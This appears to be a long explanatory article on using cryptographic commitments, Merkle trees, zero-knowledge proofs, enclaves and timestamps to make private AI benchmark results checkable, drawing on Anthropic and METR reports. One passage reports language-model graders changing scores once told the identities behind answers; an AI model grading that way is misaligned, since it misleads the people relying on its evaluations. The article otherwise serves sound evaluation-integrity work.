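# Cryptographic commitments and zero-knowledge proofs for private AI benchmark results

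## The claim to be checked and the tools for checking it

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. AI developers use benchmarks to compare models, and when the tasks and the model are both public, anyone with enough computing power can repeat the test. A benchmark result is private when the developer keeps the tasks, the model, or both secret, and outsiders see only the score. Cryptographic commitments and zero-knowledge proofs can support such a score without revealing the secret data. With a commitment, the developer fixes the tasks or the model in advance, so that others can detect any later change. With a zero-knowledge proof, the developer can show that a particular calculation on the hidden data produced the score.

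*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) describes a company that keeps its model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) private. Without cryptographic methods for checking results, such a company can invent the model's outputs, or just the average, and readers have to trust the figure. The paper assumes that the test itself is public. When a developer measures how well its models do AI research, readers may not have the tasks either.

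### Two published figures

Each time Anthropic releases a Claude model, it gives the model some code that trains a small AI model and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same correctness checks. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times over the starting code in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Anthropic warns against relying on the figure of 52, because it depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, and says that the comparison between models is more informative. That comparison is valid only if the code, the checks and the time allowed stayed the same between the two dates, and the post does not include the code.

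The other, looser figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which in September 2026 introduced an R&D Automation Index that estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works with no human in the loop). At AL3 the AI "collaborates" by doing large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads" by doing most of the job itself after a person gives a broad instruction and while that person keeps watch. Anthropic put 26% of the work at AL4 in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. It put more than 90% at AL3 or above and found none at AL5.

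To get these numbers, Anthropic examined internal records, including Slack messages, and had its own models do the rating. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company concedes there is no standard method and that having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work carries a risk. If over 90% of the work is at AL3 or above and 26% is at AL4, then at least 64% is at AL3, one step below the level counted in the headline figure. A slightly more generous rater could therefore raise that figure a good deal, and a stricter one could lower it.

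### What can be false in a score

Suppose a developer announces that its newest, unreleased model scores 62% on 40 secret AI research and engineering tasks. The model attempted each task 5 times, for a total of 200 runs. Each run used about 500,000 tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words), so the total was about 100 million. The 62% figure depends on seven separate statements, any of which can be false while the other six are true.

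| Part | What the developer states | How it can be false |
|---|---|---|
| Task set | These 40 tasks, chosen before the test | The developer replaced hard tasks after seeing the results |
| Model | The newest model, with one fixed set of weights | A different model did the runs, or a copy that had trained on the tasks |
| Scaffold (the prompts, tools, memory and control code through which the model works) | The standard one | The developer built a special one for this test, or a poor one |
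| Number of attempts | 5 runs per task | The model made 20, and the developer kept 5 |
| Grader (the program, model or person that turns a run into a score) | It passes only correct solutions | It passes broken solutions, or fails good ones |
| Averaging | Passes divided by all 200 runs | The developer counted a task as solved if any run passed |
| Choice of what to report | This was the test | The developer ran several tests and published the best |

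The averaging row matters because the choice of rule can change the score more than a new model would. Suppose 14 of the 40 tasks pass on all five runs, 6 never pass, and the remaining 20 pass on some runs, for 54 passes in total. Dividing passes by runs gives 124 out of 200, or 62%. Counting every task with at least one pass gives 34 out of 40, or 85%. Counting only the tasks that pass every time gives 14 out of 40, or 35%. All three scores correctly describe the same 200 runs, so a score without its averaging rule is close to meaningless.

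Anthropic's post shows how much the choice of tasks can affect a result. The company took 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher was about to take a detour, showed Claude models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the human had the better idea. Mythos Preview won 64% of the time. On a separate set of 127 moments, where the human's next move had been strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. Anthropic published both figures and explained why it had picked the first set. A company that published only the 64%, without the explanation, would have misled its readers even though the figure was calculated correctly.

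A name is also a weak way to identify a model. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that outsiders know the unreleased systems behind Anthropic's recent internal progress by codenames such as Model 2 and Model 3, which differ from Anthropic's internal ones. Developers often retrain and adjust models, so two scores under one codename may come from different weights, and a reader of the report cannot tell whether they do.

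### Who distrusts whom, and in which direction

The developer needs to protect its model weights and its benchmark tasks. Anyone who obtains the weights can run the model, and tasks drawn from internal research can reveal methods to competitors. Published tasks also tend to end up in training data, and a high score may then reflect memorization more than skill. An outside evaluator keeps its own tasks secret from the developer because the developer could train on them. The public has neither the tasks nor the weights, and it has reasons not to trust either party completely.

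The usual remedy is to let a trusted outsider inspect the data. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, spent part of 2026 examining Anthropic's data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the conclusions openly, but Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions on the grounds that the details are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. Anthropic also plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable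 to that of its internal risk teams. These arrangements give the public a valuable second opinion, but the public still has to take someone's word for the results.

Cryptography could narrow that gap for numbers, but it would do less for arguments. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, in part because a staff survey had problems of sample size, framing and coarse questions. A proof that someone had averaged the survey answers correctly would not have addressed those objections.

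It also matters which way a developer might want to cheat. The obvious way is to inflate the score, since a high score attracts customers and investors. South and colleagues add that a provider may be tempted to advertise one model and serve another, because a better model may cost more to run.

Safety policies create the opposite incentive, to report low scores, because developers use them to name capability levels that call for stricter precautions, which a score just under the threshold would avoid. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed its early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, read the later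 assessment as a sign that Anthropic had already passed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

Even without bad faith, a company can word an accurate result in a way that favors it. Anthropic wrote in its public report of August 2026 that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two, called that estimate more likely too high than too low, and added that a true figure above two seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two", though both descriptions are accurate.

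Lowering a score is also easier than raising one. The developer with the 40 tasks could give its model poorly designed tools, or cut the token budget from 500,000 to 50,000 per run, and then report a poor result without stating anything false.

### Hashes, commitments, proofs and enclaves

A hash is a short fixed-length fingerprint of a file. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns a file of any length into 64 characters. The fingerprint of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Some files must share a fingerprint because there are more possible files than fingerprints, but with a sound hash function nobody can find such a pair in practice. For SHA-256, the general method takes around 2^128 attempts, far more than any computer could make. A person who has kept only the fingerprint can therefore recognise the exact file years later. If Anthropic had published a hash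 of its starting code and correctness checks in May 2025, an auditor could have confirmed in April 2026 that the files were the same, without the public having to see them.

A commitment is a published value that fixes a secret without revealing it. Suppose a forecaster wants credit for predicting an election but doesn't want to influence the vote. She writes down the winner's name, adds a long string of random characters called a salt, and publishes the hash of the two together. The salt stops people from hashing each candidate's name until one matches. After the election she reveals the name and the salt, and anyone can recompute the hash. Cryptographers call this last step the opening. A commitment must be hiding, so that outsiders cannot learn the secret from it, and binding, so that its author cannot change the secret later. The developer in the example can commit to its 40 tasks before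 the first run and, separately, to its model's weights. Unlike a codename, a weight commitment changes if a single parameter changes.

Binding only protects against swaps. No one can tell from the forecaster's hash whether her prediction was clever, or from a commitment to 40 tasks whether they are easy or hard.

A commitment also does not show that the score is right. To show that, the developer needs a zero-knowledge proof, which proves that a statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else about the data. For example, suppose two balls are identical except that one is red and the other green, and the verifier (the party that checks the proof) cannot tell red from green. The prover (the party that makes the proof) wants to convince her that the colours differ. She puts the balls behind her back, either swaps them or leaves them as they were, shows them again, and asks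 him whether she swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, he could only guess, and he would be right half the time. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is below one in a million, so 20 correct answers convince her that the colours differ, but she still does not know which ball is red. The small remaining chance of fooling her illustrates soundness, the property that a false statement passes the check only with negligible probability.

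For a benchmark, the statement to be proved would be roughly that the prover holds weights matching one commitment and tasks matching another, and that running the model on those tasks gives 124 passes in 200 runs. The proof is a file that anyone can check without interacting with the prover. South and colleagues built proofs of this kind for models with private weights and public test data. Each proof includes a hash of the weights, so a customer can later demand evidence that the model currently in use is the one that produced the score.

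The proof establishes that a model exists whose run over the data gives the stated result. This is the right kind of evidence for a buyer, because it gives a lower bound on the model's ability. An official who worries about a safety threshold wants an upper bound, which a proof of a 62% score doesn't provide, because the same model might reach 90% with better tools.

An enclave uses hardware to achieve a similar result. It is an isolated, encrypted environment inside a computer that even the machine's operator cannot read. Suppose two colleagues want to know who earns more without revealing their salaries. They agree on a small program that compares two numbers and outputs only which is larger, then load it into an enclave. The hardware produces a signed report, called an attestation, that identifies the software the enclave is running. Each colleague checks the report, sends in an encrypted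 salary, and receives the result.

If the inputs are a developer's weights and an evaluator's tasks instead of salaries, and the output is a score, the result is a double-blind test in which neither side sees the other's input. The enclave runs the model much as an ordinary computer would, so it avoids most of the heavy extra calculation that a zero-knowledge proof requires. But everyone who relies on the score has to trust the chip's maker and hope that nobody has found a way to break into the chip.

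## Committing to a secret task set

Before the first run, the developer with the 40 tasks has to settle everything that could change the score. It writes the rules of the test into one document, the manifest, and publishes a hash of it. Computing the hash takes less than a second, and most of the effort goes into writing the manifest and keeping its files unchanged.

### The procedure

1. Write the manifest, m. This text file identifies the 40 tasks and sets out how the developer will run, grade and report the test.
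2. Fix the byte format. A hash function works on bytes, so the developer chooses a character encoding, a style of line ending and an order for the fields, and notes these choices at the top of the file.
3. Draw a salt, r, of 256 random bits (32 bytes) from the operating system's secure random number generator.
4. Compute c = SHA-256(r || m), where || means that the bytes of m follow directly after those of r, and publish c.
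5. Store r and m in at least two safe places, as the exact bytes that went into the hash.

To open the commitment, the developer hands over r and m. The recipient can then recompute c on a Linux machine with `cat salt.bin manifest.txt | sha256sum`. The developer also needs separate evidence of the date it published c, because the hash does not record it.

The salt must have a fixed length. If it could be any length, and the first lines of the manifest described an embarrassing task, the developer could claim when opening the commitment that those lines were part of the salt. The hash would still match because the bytes would be the same.

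An AI research task is usually a folder with a prompt, starting code, data and tests, and it may run to gigabytes, so the manifest can hold a hash of each folder instead of the folder itself. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) describes a system for auditing private benchmarks that does this. The system hashes the bytes of a single file, and for a folder it hashes a listing of the contents in a standard form. On a laptop, the software hashed 10 GiB of data in 25 seconds.

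### Binding, and a prediction that could not fail

A commitment is binding if nobody can feasibly produce a value c and two openings, (r, m) and (r′, m′), that both match c but have m ≠ m′. Halevi and Micali call this property non-ambiguity in *Practical and Provably-Secure Commitment Schemes from Collision-Free Hashing*.

Suppose a cheat opens c = SHA-256(r || m) as a different file m′ with salt r′. Both salts are 32 bytes long, so r || m and r′ || m′ are different inputs with the same hash, which is called a collision. The commitment is therefore binding if nobody can find a collision in SHA-256. This assumption has to cover a cheat who chooses both files, because finding a collision that way by brute force takes about 2^128 attempts, compared with about 2^256 to match a given file.

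Stevens, Lenstra and de Weger (2007) showed in *Predicting the winner of the 2008 US Presidential Elections* how a hash commitment fails if the committer can find collisions. They prepared twelve PDFs with the same MD5 hash, each naming a different winner, including Barack Obama, John McCain, Paris Hilton and Oprah Winfrey. On 30 November 2007 they published the hash and announced that a Sony PlayStation 3 had correctly predicted the next president, but that they would keep the prediction secret to avoid influencing voters. They explained the trick further down the same page. After the election, they could publish whichever PDF named the winner, and it would match the hash.

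Each PDF contained a hidden image object with room for random-looking bytes. Their method takes two files with different beginnings and computes bytes for each that bring MD5 to the same internal state. Identical endings then keep the two hashes equal. They made the files collide in pairs, then made the pairs collide with each other, as in a knockout tournament, so twelve files required eleven collisions. Each collision took less than two days on one PlayStation 3 and a quad-core PC, and the whole set took about three weeks. Each file contained only one candidate's name, so even a bit-by-bit inspection of the opened file would not have shown that eleven others had the same hash.

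A benchmark developer could do the same with an easy, a medium and a hard task set, then open whichever one suited the results. A salt would not prevent this, because the developer chooses the salt. A plain-text manifest with a fixed list of fields would help a little, because it has no hidden image to hold the collision bytes. The real protection is a hash function without known collisions. Xiaoyun Wang and her co-authors broke MD5 in 2004, but according to Stevens and colleagues, many practitioners assumed that her attack would have little practical effect.

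SHA-256 is much more secure, although attacks on weakened versions have improved quickly. The function mixes each block of data in 64 steps, and cryptographers measure progress by attacking versions with fewer steps. *The First Practical Collision for 31-Step SHA-256* reports an actual colliding pair, which took 1.2 hours to find with 64 processor threads. In February 2026, *Collision Attacks on SHA-256 up to 37 Steps with Improved Trail Search* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended attacks from 31 steps to 37, the first advance in 12 years. By June, *Pushing Collision Attacks on SHA-2 to 39 Steps* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had reached 38 steps, but that attack needs about 2^104 operations, which is still far too many to carry out. The paper estimates that an attack on 36 steps needs about 2^58 operations, which is feasible. Its method did not produce an effective attack on 39 steps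 of SHA-256.

That leaves a margin of 26 steps. A developer that wants its commitment to last for many years could also publish a SHA3-256 hash of the same bytes, since cheating would then require two different files that collide under both functions. A collision attack discovered in 2035 would not by itself let a developer alter a manifest from 2026, because the developer would have to match the hash of a file that already exists. This holds only if everyone accepts that c dates from 2026.

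### Hiding, and the 10,000 pull requests

Hiding is defined precisely by a game. An outsider picks two manifests, m0 and m1. The developer secretly commits to one of them and shows the outsider the commitment c, and the outsider guesses which manifest it was. The outsider's advantage is the difference between the probability of answering "m1" when c commits to m1 and the probability of answering "m1" when c commits to m0. *Commitment Schemes* (2010), a set of University of Tartu lecture slides, defines a scheme as (t, ε)-hiding if no outsider with computing time t has an advantage above ε.

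A bare hash, SHA-256(m), fails this test because the outsider can hash both manifests and compare the results with c. The same attack works on real benchmarks. Suppose a task asks the model to reproduce a pull request (a proposed change to a shared code base), and a competitor suspects that the pull request comes from a list of 10,000 public ones. If the developer has published an unsalted hash of the task file, the competitor can write a task file for each candidate and hash the files until one matches. If each file is 100 kilobytes, a laptop as fast as the one Karamuk and colleagues used could hash all 10,000 in under three seconds. The competitor needs the exact bytes, but a standard task format makes those easy to reproduce.

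Hashing all the tasks together would help, but not reliably. There are about 10^112 ways to pick 40 pull requests out of 10,000, too many to try. But a former employee who remembers 39 of the tasks and the rest of the manifest needs fewer than 10,000 guesses to find the last task.

With a 256-bit salt, the competitor has to guess both the task and r, which raises the number of combinations to about 10^81. A 32-bit salt would leave about 43 trillion combinations, which a graphics card computing ten billion short hashes a second could try in a little over an hour.

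Hiding also rests on a different assumption from binding. Halevi and Micali point out that a hash function can be collision-resistant and still leak part of its input. For example, suppose a new function computes the SHA-256 hash of a manifest and appends the manifest's last line. Any collision in this function would also be a collision in SHA-256, so it is just as binding, but it reveals the last line of every manifest. SHA-256 itself doesn't do this, but that doesn't follow from its collision resistance alone.

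Cryptographers usually fill the gap with the random oracle model, which treats the hash function as if it gave a fresh random answer to every new input. Under that assumption, an outsider can learn something about m only by trying an input that begins with the right salt. The chance of doing so within q attempts is at most q/2^256. Even for 2^80 attempts, it is at most 2^-176. Stanford's lecture notes on commitments call the model a heuristic that seems to work well in practice, but they also mention contrived schemes that are secure in the model and insecure with every actual hash function.

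Halevi and Micali give a scheme that does not rely on the random oracle model. The developer first hashes the manifest to a short value s. It then picks a long random string x and a random function h from a particular simple family, subject to h(x) = s, and publishes h together with the hash of x. To open the commitment, the developer reveals x and the manifest. Because x is much longer than its hash, the hash leaves most of x undetermined, so the published values reveal almost nothing about s, even to someone with unlimited computing power. A developer that expects to keep its tasks secret for decades might find the extra step worthwhile, but the simple formula is enough for a benchmark that will open within a year or two.

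The Stanford notes also advise against using plain SHA-256 as a random oracle. SHA-256 processes a file block by block and outputs its final state, so someone who knows only c and the input's length can continue the calculation and obtain a valid hash of the same secret manifest with extra text appended. A rival could publish this longer hash and, once the developer had opened r and m, claim to have written the same benchmark independently. The attack doesn't expose the tasks or let the developer change them. Hashing m first, so that c = SHA-256(r || SHA-256(m)), solves the problem because the input is then always 64 bytes and a checker can reject anything longer.

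Anthropic has published commitments of this general kind. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) listed SHA-3 hashes of reports on software flaws that the model had found and vendors had not yet fixed. A long prose report is hard to guess byte for byte, so its hash would hide it fairly well even without a salt. A task copied from a public repository has no such protection. Carlini and colleagues said they relied on pre-image resistance (the difficulty of working back from a hash to a file), and that for similar reasons they could not reveal a different document later. Preventing that substitution actually depends on collision resistance, since a dishonest company could prepare both documents in advance.

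### Opening one task out of 40

With a single hash over the whole manifest, the developer can open everything or nothing. If it prefers to show one task to a critic and keep the other 39 secret, it can use a Merkle tree.

The developer gives each task i its own salt s_i and computes a leaf, SHA-256(0 || i || s_i || h_i), where h_i is the hash of the task folder. It then hashes the leaves in pairs, computing SHA-256(1 || left || right) for each pair, and repeats this on the results until one value, the root, remains. Every level divides evenly into pairs only if the number of leaves is a power of two, so the developer adds 24 empty leaves to the 40 real ones to make 64. The developer writes the root into the manifest and also publishes the root next to c, so that it can open a task without opening the manifest.

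To open task 13, the developer hands over the task folder, its salt and six hashes. The checker computes the leaf for task 13 and combines it with those hashes in order:

| Step | Hash from the developer | What the checker can now compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Task 14 | The hash over tasks 13–14 |
| 2 | Tasks 15–16 | The hash over tasks 13–16 |
| 3 | Tasks 9–12 | The hash over tasks 9–16 |
| 4 | Tasks 1–8 | The hash over tasks 1–16 |
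| 5 | Tasks 17–32 | The hash over tasks 1–32 |
| 6 | Tasks 33–40 and the empty leaves | The root |

If the final result equals the published root, task 13 was in the set. The six hashes take 192 bytes. The number of hashes grows only with the logarithm of the set's size, so a million tasks would need 20.

The leading 0 or 1 in the formula prevents anyone from passing off a hash from higher in the tree as a leaf. The position i stops the developer from presenting task 13 as task 30. *OVIG* (2026), a scheme for checking AI training, also includes the position in its leaves. Each task has its own salt so that opening one task doesn't expose the task next to it to guessing. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes a Merkle tree over training documents whose leaves have no salt, so opening one document also reveals the unsalted hash of the document next to it. If the benchmark's leaves had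 no salt, opening task 13 would let someone test the 10,000 guesses against the leaf for task 14. Using one salt for all the tasks would not prevent this, because opening task 13 would reveal the salt.

Forty salts are awkward to store, so the developer can compute them all from one random 32-byte secret with a keyed hash. Disclosing s_13 then reveals nothing about s_14, but anyone who obtains the secret can test guesses against all 40 tasks. The reference software of Karamuk and colleagues also derives its salts from one secret.

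The format should also give every empty leaf a fixed, publicly known value. If the format allowed random values, the developer could hide 24 spare tasks in the empty leaves and later choose which 40 to call the benchmark. With fixed values, the developer can publish two hashes, one over tasks 1–32 and one over tasks 33–40, and anyone can fill in the empty leaves, recompute the root and confirm that the tree has no more than 40 tasks.

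For a set this small, a plain list of 40 salted hashes would work as well as a Merkle tree. Karamuk and colleagues use such lists, which take about 67 bytes per item, so 40 tasks would need under 3 kilobytes. They mention a Merkle version as future work because the lists become unwieldy for very large sets. With a tree, the published value stays at 32 bytes however many tasks there are.

### What the manifest has to contain

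A commitment to the tasks alone would leave most of the score open to later adjustment. The manifest should also settle these points:

| Entry | What the developer writes down | Dispute it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Grader | A hash of the grading code, or the exact grading model and its prompt, with the pass mark | Whether the developer relaxed the tests after seeing failures |
| Scaffold | A hash of the prompts, tools, memory and control code | Whether the model got better tools halfway through |
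| Model | The weight commitment and the sampling settings | Whether a later version did some of the runs |
| Token and time budgets | 500,000 tokens a run, which tokens count, the time limit and the hardware | Whether promising runs got extra time |
| Attempts | 5 per task, 200 in all | Whether the developer made 20 and kept 5 |
| Exclusion rule | Which faults cancel a run, and how to repeat it | Whether failures became "technical errors" |
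| Reporting rule | Passes divided by all 200 runs, for publication whatever the result | Whether the developer chose among 62%, 85% and 35% afterwards |
| Opening date | The day, and which parts will open | Whether the developer is late or has refused |

The exclusion rule is easy to neglect, but it can change the score noticeably. In the running example, 124 of 200 runs pass, a score of 62%. If the developer later decides that server trouble affected 10 of the failed runs and drops them, the score rises to 65%. If it instead declares three of the six never-solved tasks defective and drops their 15 runs, the score rises to 67%. Either decision may be right, but nobody can tell whether it is if the developer made it after seeing the results. A good rule lists causes that a person can check without knowing whether the run passed, such as a machine losing power, and requires the affected run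 to be repeated.

*Know2Guess* (2026), a benchmark that tests language models at the limits of their knowledge, is a useful example to follow. Before scoring the test set, it hashed the test files, prompts, model settings, list of planned experiments, and code for running, grading and averaging. It accepted an output file only if the file had the right dataset hash and answered exactly the questions in the test set. When a software incompatibility spoiled part of a run, it discarded the partial output and repeated the run from the first question.

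A token budget needs to specify which tokens count as well as how many are allowed. An agent scaffold may send the whole conversation back to the model at every step, so a run that writes 50,000 new tokens can process several million. A developer that has committed only to "500,000 tokens" could later count only the new ones, which would allow a much longer run.

If the grader is a language model, the manifest should also specify what the grader sees. *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (Pardasani and Singh, 2026) reports a pilot study in which language models changed their scores on some tasks and sensitive questions after being told the identities behind the answers. The manifest can require the developer to remove model names from the transcripts before grading.

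If the developer wants to fix the tasks before it finishes training the model, it can put a selection rule in the manifest, such as "the final checkpoint of the training run that began on 1 March", and publish the weight commitment separately before the first test run.

The developer only has to hash the parts of this that would reveal the tasks or the model. It could publish the budgets, the number of attempts, and the exclusion and reporting rules in plain text on the day it publishes c. Critics could then object to a poor rule before the runs, while it is still easy to change, instead of discovering it when the developer opens the commitment.

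Publishing c does not prove that a manifest exists. Carlini and colleagues say their own committed files "could be empty". A developer could also have privately tried the tasks on its model before committing to them.

### Lost salts, changed files and moving parts

An honest developer can fail to open its commitment through carelessness. If it loses the salt r, it can still show the manifest, but nobody can verify that the manifest matches c, and nobody can compute r from the hash. Outsiders cannot distinguish this accident from a refusal. In the system that Karamuk and colleagues designed, an item without a valid opening counts as failed, whatever the reason, and a benchmark developer should expect the same treatment. The salt needs the same quality of backups and the same secrecy as the tasks, since anyone who has r and c can test guesses about the manifest.

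Small changes to the bytes can also make the check fail, even when the contents look identical on the screen. If a text editor adds a line break after "hello" when it saves the file, as many do, the SHA-256 hash begins 5891b5b5 instead of 2cf24dba. Windows and Linux mark line endings differently, and Git, the most common version-control program, can convert one style to the other when it copies files to a new machine.

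The hash of structured data also depends on formatting. In *Utility-Aware Data Pricing*, the commitment to a model is a hash of its parameters and salt in JSON, a common text format for data. Two programs can write the same JSON data with different spacing, different field order, or 0.10 instead of 0.1, and each version has a different hash. Karamuk and colleagues address this by specifying the order and width of every field and providing test cases with known results. They then checked that a second, independently written program produced the same hashes.

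The more serious gaps come from things the hash never covered. A task may run in a container, a packaged copy of an operating system and its software. Developers often refer to a container image by a label such as "python:3.12", which the image's maintainers regularly move to newer builds. The manifest would still match c after such a change, but the task could have become easier or impossible. *SaltBench* (2026), a protocol for testing methods of writing machine-checked software, identifies its images by digest, which is a hash of the image. It also records hashes for the prompts, checkers and compilers, and its script stops a stage from running if the checker's hash has changed. A digest does not preserve the image, so the developer should also archive a copy. Otherwise, if the online registry deletes the image, the developer can prove which image it used but can no longer run it.

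Web access is harder to control. If a task tells the model to download a dataset or read documentation, the website's owner can change the task at any time, and a solution may appear online between two tests. The developer can save the pages, include them in the task folder and cut off the live internet. This makes the test repeatable but less like real research, where finding the right page is part of the work. If the developer keeps live access, it should state this in the manifest and save a copy of every page the model fetched. A grading model accessed over the internet has the same weakness, because its provider can update or withdraw it.

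The developer can find most of these faults in a rehearsal before publishing c. They can give r, m and the archived files to a colleague with a clean computer, who recomputes the hash, opens one task through the tree and runs the grader on a solution with a known score.

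## Dating the commitment and opening it later

A hash does not show when it was computed. The developer with the 40 tasks could run its tests in March, write a manifest to suit the results in April, and claim in May that it had published the hash in February. A date on the developer's own website proves little, because the developer can edit the page. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges this weakness in its vulnerability disclosure dashboard. In November 2026 the dashboard listed 7,349 hashes of reports on software flaws, with a note that each "date committed" comes from the company's own records and can be earlier than the day Anthropic computed the hash.

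To prove a date, the developer needs evidence that it cannot produce alone. Putting everything public (c, the Merkle root over the tasks and the plain-text rules) into one announcement file lets a single timestamp cover it all. A journalist or a rival can also timestamp the file without the developer's help. Nobody could have guessed c before the developer computed it, so an early timestamp is good evidence whoever obtained it.

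### Timestamp authorities and public logs

A timestamp authority is a service that signs a hash together with the current time. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001), which most people call RFC 3161, sets out the usual procedure. The developer sends the authority a hash of the announcement file and a random number. The authority never sees the file. It returns a signed token containing the hash, the time, a serial number and the same random number. The matching random number shows that the reply is not a copy of an old one. Anyone with the authority's certificate can check the signature later.

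The token gives the time to the second or better, which is far more precise than a benchmark needs. However, a dishonest authority can sign a false time, and so can a thief who has stolen its key. The theft also makes every token signed with that key suspect, including those with the correct time. To guard against these problems, Adams and colleagues suggest that the authority keep a record of all the tokens it issues, and that the user get a second token from a different authority. They also advise stamping old tokens again from time to time, since no signing key stays secure forever. Sigstore's *Timestamps*, a guide from an open-source project for signing software, lists several public authorities, including FreeTSA and DigiCert, so getting a second token takes little effort.

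An append-only public log is a list that anyone can read. Its operator can add entries but cannot change existing ones without being detected. The log is a Merkle tree. Each time it grows, the operator publishes a new root and can prove that the new tree contains the old one unchanged. Sigstore runs one such log, Rekor, for software signatures. Whoever adds an entry gets an inclusion proof, the short list of hashes that connects the entry to the root.

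A log proves the order of its entries better than it proves when they were made. Sigstore acknowledges that someone could change the times recorded by the first version of Rekor without detection, because Rekor took them from its own clock and stored them outside the tree. According to Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA*, the second version gives no signed time and relies on a separate timestamp authority. Sigstore also replaces the log periodically and eventually shuts down the old one, so the developer should store the inclusion proof with the salt.

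An operator could also show different versions of a log to different people. Independent witnesses guard against this by signing each new root after checking that the log has only grown. When Sigstore launched the second version of its log, it said it would add witnesses soon.

### OpenTimestamps, step by step

OpenTimestamps replaces the trusted authority with the Bitcoin blockchain, a public record of payments to which competing computers, called miners, add a block about every ten minutes. Its creator, the Bitcoin developer Peter Todd, made it free to use by combining any number of hashes into one Bitcoin transaction. The developer would use it like this:

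1. Run `ots stamp announcement.txt`. The program hashes the file, adds some random bytes and hashes the result again.
2. The program sends this value to public servers. They gather all the values that arrive within one second into a Merkle tree and pass its root to a calendar server, which stores it. After about a second, the developer has a small file, `announcement.txt.ots`, containing an incomplete timestamp.
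3. The calendar server combines the roots it has received into another tree and puts the top hash into a Bitcoin transaction.
4. A miner includes the transaction in a block. The block begins with an 80-byte header, which holds the time and the root of a Merkle tree over all the block's transactions.
5. A few hours later, run `ots upgrade announcement.txt.ots`. The program downloads the missing hashes, and from then on the proof works even if the calendar server disappears.
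6. To check the date, anyone with the two files and a running Bitcoin node can enter `ots verify announcement.txt.ots`. The program recomputes every hash from the announcement up to the block header and prints the time.

If the developer later changes one byte of the announcement, all the hashes above it change, and the last one no longer matches the header. The servers cannot forge a date either. At worst, they can go offline before the developer has upgraded the timestamp.

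The method works well for large numbers of files. Bitcoin Magazine's *OpenTimestamps Has Timestamped the Entire Internet Archive* describes how Todd stamped 750 million files. A single tree over that many files has 30 levels, so only about 30 hashes are needed to link each file to the top.

Bitcoin timestamps are less precise than a timestamping authority's. Miners set the time in the block header themselves, and Todd expects it to be right to within two or three hours, and almost certainly within a day. To allow for miners who backdate their blocks, Todd (2016), in *Interpreting nTime for the purpose of Bitcoin-attested timestamps*, proposed that the checker take the latest time among the block and several that follow it, then add two hours for honest clock errors. If half of all mining power were dishonest, the chance that dishonest miners produced seven blocks in a row would be 0.5^7,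 or under 1%.

Tom Harding replied on the same mailing list that dishonest miners could work on a separate chain until it was seven blocks long, without having to find seven blocks in a row. With half the mining power, they would eventually succeed. Todd conceded that his figure assumed miners would not give up income to fake a date. He added that a checker whose node follows the main chain would reject the separate one.

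None of this matters much for a benchmark if the developer waits two days between the timestamp and the first run. The developer could also get a timestamp token for the same file from a timestamping authority, so that a forger would have to compromise both the authority and Bitcoin.

### Showing that a file is not older than a date

A timestamp shows that a file existed by a certain time, but the file could be years older. To show that it is no older than a certain date, the developer can include information that nobody could have known before then, as kidnappers do when they photograph a hostage with the day's newspaper.

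A public randomness beacon serves this purpose better than a newspaper. It publishes a new random value at fixed intervals, and anyone can check that the value is genuine. A group of organisations called the League of Entropy runs a beacon called drand. The group's computers jointly sign the number of each round, and the signature is the random value. *`quicknet` is live on the League of Entropy mainnet* (Romailler, 2023) describes a version that produces a value every three seconds. Nobody could predict a value unless 12 of the 22 computers then in the network colluded.

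Suppose the manifest contains the drand value for noon on 1 October, and a timestamp shows that the manifest's hash existed by noon on 2 October. The developer must have finished the manifest within those 24 hours, but could have written the tasks a year earlier and added the drand value just before hashing the manifest.

The beacon is more useful for dating the runs. A developer could secretly finish all 200 runs in September, then write a manifest to fit the results and timestamp it in October. The manifest can rule this out by requiring each run to take its random seed (the number that determines the model's random choices) from a beacon value published after the timestamp. September's runs would then have the wrong seeds. Someone still has to confirm that the developer used the right ones, for example by repeating a few runs. The rule also doesn't prevent private practice runs.

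### Ways of opening

Opening a benchmark lets others judge the tasks, but later models may train on them. Carlini and colleagues turned to undiscovered software flaws partly because, when a model outputs a known flaw, it is hard to tell whether it found the flaw or reproduced it from its training data. If the developer publishes all 40 tasks after its model scores 62%, it cannot fairly compare its next model with that one. The developer can reduce this problem by choosing who sees the tasks and when.

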